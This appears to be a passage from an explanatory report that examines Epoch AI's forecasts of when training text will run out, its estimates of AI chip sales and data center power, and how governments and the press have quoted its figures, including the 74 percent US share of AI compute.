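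The date also depends on the size of the model being trained. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers often train a smaller model on more text than the 20-to-1 ratio suggests, which Epoch AI calls overtraining. Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, 11 times the usual ratio, and Llama 3.1 405B on about 39.

A model overtrained by a factor of 5 reaches the limit of the stock of human-written text with a fifth of the compute it would otherwise need. If compute grows fivefold a year, it reaches that limit one year earlier. Overtraining by a factor of 100 brings the date forward by almost three years. Both results agree with Epoch AI's estimates of 2027 for fivefold overtraining and 2025 for hundredfold overtraining. Epoch AI's model of developers' profits suggests that even hundredfold overtraining could make commercial sense if demand responds strongly enough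 to quality and price.

### Why the 2022 forecast gave an earlier date

The 2022 paper defined high-quality text as books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia, computer code and web pages that had passed some filter, such as votes from readers. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of digitized books, papers and public code files, and assumed that these would make up 30 to 50 percent of a good dataset. This gave an estimate of 9 trillion words of high-quality text, or about 11 trillion tokens. The largest datasets already held about 2 trillion words, so the median estimate for when high-quality text would run out was 2024. For all text regardless of quality, they expected a shortage between 2030 and 2050.

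Epoch AI raised its estimate of high-quality text fivefold because Penedo and colleagues showed in 2023 that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections. It added the factor of 2 to 5 because Muennighoff and colleagues showed the same year that models can learn from repeated text. Together these changes multiply the old estimate by 10 to 25 and explain most of the rise to 300 trillion.

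The first forecast was right about the growth of datasets. Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens passed the central estimate of the high-quality stock in the middle of 2024, the forecast's median date for a dataset to do so. But developers didn't run out of training text, because much of what the 2022 paper had classed as low-quality turned out to be useful.

The team was not very confident either that a shortage of data would hold AI back. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, they called their own assumptions "unrealistic" and put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20 percent. This rough figure came from a poll of some of Epoch's staff. It is much closer to a prediction about AI progress than the exhaustion dates are, but far fewer people quoted it.

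### Objections and replies

Public web text is only part of what people write. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold roughly 760 trillion tokens, more than the indexed web. They get this by dividing the text on each platform by its share of web traffic, which gives 140 trillion tokens when based on Reddit and 3,000 trillion when based on Facebook. Instant messages could add another 1,000 trillion. They argue that all this text would postpone the shortage by only a few years, because demand more than doubles every year. They also doubt that developers could get it, since competing companies hold it and the law restricts its use.

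Epoch AI gives a similar answer about images and video. Counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens, it estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. The figure of 30 is a compromise between estimates of three and several hundred, so these totals are very rough.

Some of the arithmetic also looks wrong. A trillion seconds of YouTube video a year for ten years should give 300 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion, so its total for video is about three times too low. For instant messages, the team multiplied by the number of words per token instead of dividing, which undercounted the tokens by about a third. Correcting either mistake would delay the shortage by less than a year at 2.4-fold growth, so the reply still holds.

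Readers of the LessWrong post worried that as models filled the web with their own output, later models would learn from it and might pick up its faults. One reader proposed training a classifier to filter out AI-generated text. Another answered that such text can be both poor and hard to detect, and the first reader withdrew the idea. The problem has since grown. According to research by the company Graphite, cited in Stanford HAI's 2026 report, more than half of newly published online content has been AI-generated since January 2025. This doesn't reduce the stock of older human text, but it makes new human text harder to find.

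After running out of new text, developers could keep the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and train ever larger models on it. By the paper's estimate, this could bring the same gains as up to 100 times more compute under normal scaling, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Progress would slow over three to six years and then level off. The team thinks AI needs new techniques to keep advancing beyond 2030, such as better synthetic data (text that AI models write for training) or models that learn more from less data. It expects developers to find them, because companies will spend more on the problem as text becomes scarce. On this view, developers will have to change their methods around 2028, and AI may well keep improving after that.

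### How readers used the forecast

Stanford HAI has quoted the forecast in three successive editions of its AI Index, with varying care. The *AI Index Report 2024* said that developers could exhaust high-quality text "by 2024", the year the report came out, and gave the intervals only in a table. Palazzolo, in *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, an article for The Information, took this claim to mean that the text would probably run out "sometime this year".

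By then, the forecast was 17 months old and Epoch AI was about to replace it. In *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Quach (2024) checked with Sevilla, who said there would still be enough public data "five or six years from now". Anyone who read only the AI Index would have seen a date that Epoch AI no longer believed.

The 2025 edition was much better. It gave 2026 to 2032 as an 80 percent interval and explained both reasons for the revision. However, it described the new dates as only slightly different from the old ones, even though the change was from 2024 to 2028.

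Stanford HAI's 2026 edition kept the range but dropped the 80 percent probability and the median. It said that, "under certain assumptions", the depletion date could fall between 2026 and 2032. Readers can't tell from this that Epoch AI left a one-in-five chance of a date outside the range, or that it considered 2028 a better guess than 2026. A policy commentary, Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, then attributed the range to "some projections" and concluded that AI's growth may be running on "finite fuel".

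News reports often kept only part of the range. O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*, gave the full range in the text but only "as early as 2026" in the headline. In January 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *The Structural Limits of Artificial Intelligence* described an old Epoch AI warning as recent and shortened its range by two years, reporting that high-quality text could run out between 2026 and 2030.

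The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives governments a less worrying outlook, citing forecasts that the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits on data.

### What has happened since the window opened

The forecast is hard to check because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the dataset sizes of several of their largest models. According to Stanford HAI, leading models whose dataset sizes are known were trained on tens of trillions of tokens. If Meta's dataset had grown 2.4-fold a year, it would have reached about 55 trillion tokens by the end of 2025 and would be nearing 125 trillion now. The published sizes up to 2025 roughly match the forecast, and they show no sign of the hundredfold overtraining that would have used up the stock in 2025. No developer is known to have reached 300 trillion tokens by late 2026,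 but this is little evidence for or against the forecast, because its median date is 2028.

There are some hints that leading developers ran short of useful text earlier than forecast. Prominent researchers have claimed that the supply of good human text is already exhausted, which they call "peak data". The blogger Nils Durner reports that OpenAI researchers, discussing GPT-4.5, described model training as limited by data and no longer by compute. His report is secondhand but plausible. A company can run short well before it reaches Epoch AI's total, because the total counts everything Google can index, including text that a developer can't collect or doesn't have permission to use.

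Developers have also found ways to train models on less text. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models on far fewer tokens than their leading rivals by removing duplicates and choosing the text carefully. Stanford HAI says that one of them, with about a ninetieth of Grok 4's parameters, performs comparably to it on several benchmarks, including a 2025 mathematics competition. That description is generous, since the report's own chart shows that Olmo 3 scored 78 percent in the competition and Grok 4 scored 93 percent. Still, the result is strong for such a small model, and it suggests that a dataset's size is becoming a worse guide to a model's quality.

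Synthetic data has been less successful as a replacement for human text in pre-training. In early experiments, researchers trained each model on the previous one's output, and the results became steadily narrower and worse. Researchers later found, using small language models, that this doesn't happen if the synthetic text adds to the real text instead of replacing it. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, according to Stanford HAI, but the final model is no better than one trained on real text. Models trained only on synthetic data have done well mainly when they were small or had narrow tasks.

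Synthetic data works much better in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives a model problems to solve, grades its attempts and adjusts it to make the successful ones more likely. A program can often do the grading in mathematics and coding, so the model can learn from its own attempts without new human text. Developers have shifted some of their effort from pre-training to this kind of work, as GPT-5 showed. Epoch AI's compute-based projection assumes that more training compute means more demand for text, so it will give too early a date if developers keep shifting compute to reinforcement learning. They will need a growing supply of good problems instead, which the forecast doesn't cover.

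Companies are also buying data. The New York Times agreed in May 2025 to let Amazon train on its content, and Meta was reportedly in talks with other news organizations. Stanford HAI takes such deals as a sign that developers are adapting to a shrinking supply of open data. They may be, but the deals add little text. An archive of 10 million articles with 1,000 tokens each would add 10 billion tokens, or 1/30,000 of Epoch AI's estimated stock of human-written text. Buyers are more likely paying for quality, fresh reporting or protection from lawsuits.

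Between April and November 2026, Epoch AI's page about scaling listed new research on compute, chips and robots, but no new estimate of the stock of text. The forecast range that readers still quote, 2026 to 2032, dates from June 2024, three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

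## Counting AI chips, data centers and their electricity use

Chips and data centers leave more public evidence than training runs and training data do. Publicly traded chipmakers have to report their revenue, and a company can't easily hide a data center that draws as much power as a city. Epoch AI uses this evidence for its datasets on both. Its estimates were within about 15 percent of the total Nvidia disclosed, but 1.8 times the total Amazon disclosed.

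### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI uses its catalogue of chip specifications to convert any mix of chips into H100-equivalents. It compares their peak speeds in 8-bit number formats, in which an H100 runs twice as fast as in BF16:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit speed per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 operations per second)

Some chipmakers advertise double the usable speed because they assume "sparse" calculations, in which the chip can skip half the numbers. Epoch AI halves those figures. Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents can change the totals a lot. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese designer Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025. Each runs at 512 trillion operations a second, or 0.26 of an H100, so the year's sales equal about 29,000 H100s.

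Counting the chips is harder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data sets out a separate approach for each of six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. For Nvidia, the largest, it divides revenue by price. A simplified calculation for the Hopper generation (the H100 and the similar H200), in the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, goes like this:

1. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of "compute" revenue, which excludes most networking equipment.
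2. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of this came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. At 97 percent, hardware brought in about $99 billion.
3. Going mostly by what Nvidia told investors, about 80 percent of that was for Hopper chips, or $79 billion.
4. Press and analyst reports suggest an average price of $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024, with a midpoint of about $28,200.
5. Dividing the revenue by the price gives 2.8 million chips. Each counts as one H100-equivalent, because the H200 differs mainly in its memory.

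The price range alone allows for 2.5 to 3.2 million chips, and the other inputs are uncertain too. To combine such ranges, Epoch AI typically draws a random value from each, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The middle 90 percent of the results is the 90 percent credible interval.

Estimating the number of Google's chips, called TPUs, takes more guesswork. Google buys them from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in 2025. Around 65 percent came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of that to Google. Neither company publishes the price per chip, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the parts and assumes that Broadcom keeps about 60 percent of the selling price as gross profit. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would then sell for $2,500. For the newest TPU of 2025,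 this method gives a price of about $12,000. Two outside estimates are close to that, but another is $8,000, and at that price the same money would have bought 50 percent more chips.

### How the chip counts compare with company disclosures

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is 8 percent above his figure for Hopper and 15 percent below it for Blackwell. This is encouraging, but the test isn't independent, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper price estimates partly to fit Huang's statement. The revenue figures match less well. Huang put Hopper sales at $100 billion, while Epoch AI's breakdown implies about $126 billion.

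Amazon provided a better test because it disclosed its figure after Epoch AI had published an estimate. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs. A month later, Amazon said that just over 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI switched to Amazon's figure and left its original, mistaken estimate on the page.

The mistake arose because Epoch AI had to guess what share of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were at two large sites. It thought these sites held about a million of the chips at the end of 2025. Amazon's figure implies that this was over 70 percent of the total, a larger share than Epoch AI had assumed.

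The revised estimates are still not quite consistent. Epoch AI now estimates that Amazon had received about 750,000 Trainium2 chips by mid-2025, the same number it estimates were running at the two sites then. That leaves none for use elsewhere, although SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, reports that Anthropic was already using Amazon's chips before the two sites opened. Either the chips arrived earlier than Epoch AI thinks or the sites opened later.

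Epoch AI has no disclosure from Huawei, so it combines estimates from outside analysts. For 2025, it estimates 200,000 of the older Ascend 910B chip and 600,000 of the newer 910C, or 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. This interval looks too narrow because it excludes the research firm Bernstein's estimate of 350,000 of each chip, or about 395,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion. The US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000 chips in total, though it may count only those made entirely within China. Epoch AI reasonably preferred SemiAnalysis's much higher number because it came with more detail.

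SemiAnalysis also supplies many of the prices and production figures behind the other estimates, so agreement between Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis doesn't amount to two independent findings.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*.

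The separate dataset on users counts computing power for research, training and inference (running a trained model to answer requests), according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Owner and user can differ even when the owner is a developer. For example, SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Regulators need the figures on users to find out which companies could train a very large model, while the figures on owners are more helpful for working out which companies could cut off a developer's computing power.

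### Estimating power from cooling equipment

To build its data center tracker, Epoch AI starts with news reports, company announcements and other databases, then buys satellite images of each site. The tracker's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The generators usually run on diesel and pollute the air, so the developer normally needs an air quality permit. The permit application gives the number and size of the generators, and often the number of planned buildings.

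Cooling equipment is useful because almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from features such as the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

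IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness is the ratio of the whole facility's maximum power to that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI normally uses 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

On one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building stated that the towers could handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is about 212 MW of cooling by the industry's standard conversion. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of the whole site at 237 MW as of September 2026.

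Not every estimate will be this good. Judging by product specifications, a unit's real capacity could be half or double what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure, but it had already adjusted the model to fit those cases. For a typical site, it expects its estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts initially mistook air-based cooling equipment for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was implausible for a building of that size.

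If Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it can estimate the power its computing equipment needs without using data on the cooling. It multiplies the number of chips by the power each one needs in a server, then adds 14 percent for other computing equipment. Epoch AI trusts this method more but can't use it as often. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six sources for the total power of each building, with figures from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW.

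The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's method is public, while SemiAnalysis sells its rival model to companies. It also criticizes Epoch AI for not explaining how to analyze the images. Epoch AI's current documentation at least shows readers what to look for.

### The Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle

Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is a harder case because it has no external cooling units. Amazon cools it directly with outside air, so the cooling model doesn't apply. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead relies on satellite images, permits, public statements and the efficiency of Amazon's chips. It gives this timeline:

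| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | H100-equivalents | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW | 300,000 | Roofs finished more than five months earlier |
| December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW | 471,000 | Roofs finished seven months earlier, generators apparently complete |
| March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW | 686,000 | Time that earlier buildings took |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Five months after roofing, plus four for unfinished equipment |
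| March 2028 | 1–32 (projected) | 1,925 MW | 1,746,000 | Time that buildings 1–16 took |

Epoch AI counts each of the first 16 buildings as 57 MW, so that part of the timeline is a count of finished buildings. Its figure for the first step, seven buildings, works out at about 450,000 Trainium2 chips. The head of Amazon's cloud business gave a similar number in October 2025, saying that about 500,000 were running in Indiana.

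Satellites can show that a building has a roof but not whether the chips inside are running, so the later dates depend on rules of thumb. Some of those dates have slipped. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in late 2025, forecast that the site's total power would pass 1 GW in January 2026, but the current timeline implies March. In June, Epoch AI expected buildings 17 and 18 to open that month, and it has since moved the date to October. Delays of two and four months are small for construction on this scale.

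The March 2028 date is less certain. Epoch AI counts 22 months from May 2026, when it says foundations for the next buildings were visible, but its own June 3 entry describes the same land as bare, with no foundations yet. If that entry is right, the last buildings will probably open later.

The cost estimate of $39.3 billion adds little information because it is the site's IT power multiplied by $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI uses that rate, which includes $26 billion for servers and networking, whatever chips a site contains. This probably overstates Amazon's costs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000, while Nvidia charges more than $20,000 for an H100. The first 16 buildings hold about a million Trainium2 chips, which would cost about $4 billion, but the flat rate implies almost $24 billion for their servers and networking. The rest of a server also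 costs money, but it seems unlikely to account for such a large difference.

Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* found that Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first data center to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

### How fast capacity is growing

In November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 96 data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW and total facility power of 19.6 GW. The latter is well above New York City's peak demand of 11 GW, but it is a maximum, and the sites' average draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

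New Carlisle had the most IT power but ranked third in computing power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW, and Stargate Abilene had 1.02 million on 824 MW. New Carlisle ranked lower because its Trainium2 chips deliver less computing power per watt than the newer Nvidia chips at the other two sites.

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had 11 times as many in November 2026, a doubling every seven and a half months. The record for electrical power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The two rates imply that computing power per watt at the largest sites is rising by about 43 percent a year.

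Estimates for individual sites can change a lot. In June, Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus as the largest site, at 760,000 H100-equivalents, and expected it to reach a million in October. By November it had dropped out of the top five, although the fifth-largest site had only 637,000. Epoch AI must have cut its estimate or changed what it counts as one site. The June data also contained an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities" that duplicated the figures for Google Omaha, so anyone who added up the table would have counted that site twice.

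Epoch AI's chip sales data show that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter across the industry now doubles about every nine months, the 2.5-fold annual growth mentioned earlier. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, in the quarter ending in July 2026.

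An older Epoch AI figure of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 measures the total stock of chips and includes the 2023 surge. Both figures can be correct, but the older one would be a poor forecast for 2027. By Epoch AI's count, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than half of them in that year.

Peak speed also leaves out some of the improvement in chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Memory and networking help determine how quickly a chip can run a large model, and H100-equivalents don't measure either. A government that looked only at H100-equivalents would underestimate the growth in how much AI its data centers could run.

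### The power forecast with EPRI

In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the US power industry, published a joint forecast of how much electricity AI will need. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs needed 100 to 150 MW each at the time. It projects 1 to 2 GW per run by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. The reasoning comes down to one relationship:

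Growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency × growth in training time)

The forecasters assume that compute will keep growing 4.2-fold a year, as it has since 2018, while hardware becomes 33 to 52 percent more efficient and training runs become 10 to 20 percent longer each year. Dividing compute growth by these two factors gives power growth of 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. This is a little faster than the historical 2.2-fold, mainly because the longest runs already take more than 100 days, which leaves developers less room to lengthen them. Even at the historical rate, a run that needed 100 MW in 2025 would need about 5 GW in 2030.

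The weakest assumption behind the 4 GW figure is the growth in compute. If developers shift their spending from giant training runs to other uses, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, a single run may never need 4 GW. Even a 4 GW run might not need a single site, because developers have already synchronized training across data centers 15 to 50 miles apart, and EPRI expects that they could go further. A utility should treat the figure as a possible load on a region, not as a prediction that someone will ask to connect a single 4 GW site.

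The forecast for total capacity depends less on how developers train their models. Under this forecast, US AI data centers grow from 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW by 2030, over 5 percent of the country's generating capacity. Projections from chip deliveries, company investment and data center construction gave broadly similar results. In its own summary, Epoch AI adds that more than 100 GW worldwide is plausible, assuming the US keeps half of the total, a lower share than its later data suggest.

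This forecast already looks low for the near term. Growing from about 10 GW worldwide in August 2025 to 100 GW in 2030 means increasing by around 60 percent a year, which would give about 18 GW by November 2026. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks had 19.6 GW by then, and they hold less than half of the world's AI computing power. Either companies are building faster than the forecast assumed or the 5 GW starting point was too low.

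EPRI has since published broader scenarios that don't focus on training. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) says that data centers of all kinds could use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, compared with 4 to 5 percent now, depending on how many planned projects companies finish. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 5 percent, which covered only AI and was a share of generating capacity.

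### What the International Energy Agency used

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body with 32 member countries, is one of Epoch AI's most prominent official readers, but it seems to have made only narrow use of the data in *Energy and AI* (2025). The chapter that introduces AI has a chart of the training compute of "notable" AI models from 2014 to 2024. The IEA's web version of the chapter, *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, shows it next to a chart of the cost of computing on graphics chips since 2006. The first chart very likely comes from Epoch AI's model database, since "notable" is Epoch AI's own category. The second may draw on its hardware data. Readers can't easily check the training compute chart, because the IEA's *Notable AI model training compute, 2014-2024* (2025) has an image but no downloadable data.

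The agency's best-known forecast is that data centers will use more than 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year by 2030, over twice as much as when it published the report. It probably relied little on Epoch AI for this figure. According to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*, the agency called near-term projections of server shipments a "key input". Epoch AI's chip sales and data center datasets did not exist when the report came out in April 2025. The agency also thanked dozens of outside reviewers, including people from EPRI, OpenAI and Google, but nobody from Epoch AI. It seems to have used Epoch AI's numbers to explain why AI needs so much computing power, and other sources to forecast electricity use.

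By 2026 the IEA had started collecting similar data itself. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports, from the agency's own satellite tracking, that the capacity of "AI factories", its term for the most advanced AI data centers, had more than tripled in 18 months. That is at least 2.1-fold growth a year, not far from the 2.3-fold growth in Epoch AI's record for the power of a single site. The two measures differ, but the IEA's finding of very fast growth, also based on satellite data, gives some support to Epoch AI's.

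The agency barely changed its forecast for 2030. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* gives the new figures as 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030. At 60 to 80 percent of capacity, the 96 sites in Epoch AI's tracker would use about 100 to 140 TWh a year, or between 20 and 30 percent of what all the world's data centers used in 2025. A ministry planning its electricity grid needs the agency's wider count, which includes ordinary data centers. Epoch AI's tracker is more useful for finding where and when the largest new loads will appear.

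### Missing sites, secret tenants and China

Epoch AI estimates that its tracker covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI bases the world total on its own chip sales data, which are also uncertain. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 MW, too small to attract news coverage but numerous enough to have significant computing power together. The sales data leave out chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, Intel's chips and those of several startups. Epoch AI thinks these omitted chips make up less than 10 percent of the total.

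Satellite images also can't show who is renting a building. Cloud companies often keep the details of their deals with AI developers secret, including how much of a site each customer uses. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to have the most computing power of any data center in the world by late 2027, at 3.5 million H100-equivalents, but it listed neither the owner of the chips nor their user. If a developer turns out to be the tenant, estimates of its computing power in 2027 could be badly wrong.

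The largest gap in Epoch AI's coverage is China. Epoch AI relies heavily on permits that US local governments put online, and rules on publishing permits vary widely between countries. Chinese substations are often inside buildings, which makes data centers there harder to recognize from above. The June table included only one data center in China, Alibaba's in Zhangbei. In November, Epoch AI added a detailed study of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and estimated its computing power at about 78,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

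To estimate the number of chips in China, Epoch AI has to combine analysts' conflicting estimates of Huawei's output with guesses about imports, including smuggled chips. Bogaart and colleagues put China's share of the computing power delivered since 2022 at about 10 percent. If China actually had twice as much, the world total would be only about a tenth higher, but the American lead over China would be half as large.

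## The claim that the United States has 74 percent of AI computing power

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report on AI and economic growth, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 74 percent. The number comes from Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters, which covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Epoch AI later estimated national shares from customs records and got 72 percent for the United States. The new estimate supports the American figure fairly well but puts China's share at about 10 percent instead of 14.

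### How the researchers found the clusters

The Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, is a poor guide to AI computing power. Owners choose whether to submit their machines, and the ranking is based on solving equations that need far more numerical precision than AI does. Cloud companies have little reason to take part, and Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) tried to fill the gap in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They counted a system if its AI chips were on one campus and had at least 1 percent of the computing power of the largest such system at the time. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" for each 12-day window from January 2019 to early 2025, and also searched country by country. They then used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000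 web pages, which gave them about 2,500 possible clusters to check by hand. They added systems from the Top500, Epoch AI's own model database and specialist newsletters.

Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for clusters in China and Hong Kong. Pilz and colleagues have not published the analysts' methods, and they left out details that could identify Chinese clusters, because some Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had later lost their content or started to carry malware. The precaution is reasonable, but it means that outsiders will have the most trouble checking the data that was hardest to collect.

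For the national comparison, the team used 470 of the dataset's 825 entries. It dropped 99 that were too small or otherwise didn't qualify, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be single clusters, 15 whose existence was doubtful and 113 that were only planned.

For each cluster, the team looked for the type and number of chips, the owner, the location, the cost and the power needed, and estimated what the owners hadn't disclosed. Only 15 percent of the power figures came from owners. They found the computing power of the leading clusters had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, while hardware costs and power needs had roughly doubled each year. Companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in the dataset by 2025, up from 40 percent in 2019.

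### One cluster can move the national shares

In March 2025, clusters in the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the dataset, and clusters in China had about 15 percent. The largest cluster, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had slightly more than all the Chinese clusters combined. Without Colossus, the American share would have been about 70 percent.

The shares were even less stable in earlier years. China's share rose from about 20 percent in 2019 to about 40 percent at the start of 2022, and Pilz and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rise was real or only reflected which clusters they had found. One machine, Sunway OceanLight, accounted for almost a third of China's total for 2021, and they weren't sure its processors should count as AI chips.

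The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. The percentages compare speeds in 16-bit number formats, in which the American clusters had 4.8 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. In H100-equivalents the ratio was 7.7, with 850,000 in the United States and 110,000 in China. Pilz and colleagues based the conversion on each system's speed in the lowest precision its chips support, so a cluster with only a 16-bit figure counts for half as much as a cluster of H100s with the same 16-bit speed. They describe the American total as "almost 9 times larger", which matches neither ratio.

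### From the dataset to the White House

Pilz and colleagues are inconsistent about what the 75 percent measures. They describe it in their abstract as a share of the performance "in our dataset", but write in their conclusion that the United States hosts about 75 percent of global AI supercomputer performance. They justify this by saying they believe the distribution is "broadly representative", so officials who took the number as a world share had some support from the researchers.

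By the middle of 2025, the dataset's American share had fallen to 74 percent. In *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a Federal Reserve staff note published that October, Haag (2025) described the United States as "controlling an estimated 74 percent of global high-end AI compute". Haag gave China 14 percent and the European Union 4.8 percent. The data cover an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the global total, which Haag states only in the note under the chart.

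The Council of Economic Advisers did much the same three months later. It wrote that the United States "has" about 74 percent of the world's capacity as of May 2025, and put the coverage limit in a note under the chart. The chart's title is accurate, since it refers only to shares of GPU clusters weighted by performance, but people tend to quote the sentence in the text. Neither document gives a range for the figure, and neither independently confirms the other, because both took it from Epoch AI.

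Haag's caveats about China appear in an appendix, which calls indicators of Chinese high-end computing capacity "unreliable" and says that smuggling may lead to an underestimate. The appendix also cites local news reports that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources stood idle, which would mean the capacity figure overstates how much China uses. A later Federal Reserve note (2026) comes closer to an accurate description. It says the Chinese data should be treated as lower-bound estimates because they include only verified systems, but the American total is also a lower bound for the same reason.

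### When a partial sample gives a fair share

A dataset that covers 15 percent of the world's computing power can still give the right national shares, much as a poll can predict an election without asking every voter. But it has to cover about the same fraction of each country's total. If it doesn't, an analyst can correct the shares by dividing each country's observed computing power by the coverage there:

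True share = (observed power ÷ coverage in that country) ÷ (sum of the same quantity for all countries)

Suppose the dataset contains 100 units of computing power, with 75 in the United States, 15 in China and 10 elsewhere. The true shares could then be quite different:

| Coverage in the US | Coverage in China | Coverage elsewhere | True US share | True Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 15% | 75% | 15% |
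| 20% | 10% | 15% | 63% | 25% |
| 10% | 20% | 15% | 84% | 8% |

In all three cases, the dataset covers between 10 and 20 percent of the world total. The United States leads in every row, so the ranking is reliable, but the size of the lead is uncertain. The United States has 2.5 times as much computing power as China in the second row and ten times as much in the third.

Some evidence supports the second row, where the dataset misses more of China's computing power. Pilz and colleagues could confirm none of the roughly one million H20 chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and only about 1 percent of the older H800s and A800s. Their dataset included 3 percent of the advanced Nvidia chips that ByteDance reportedly owned and none of Tencent's. Chinese companies also have a reason not to disclose their supercomputers, because earlier announcements led to American sanctions. However,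 the chip counts exaggerate the gap, since the team often knew how fast a Chinese cluster was without knowing which chips it used.

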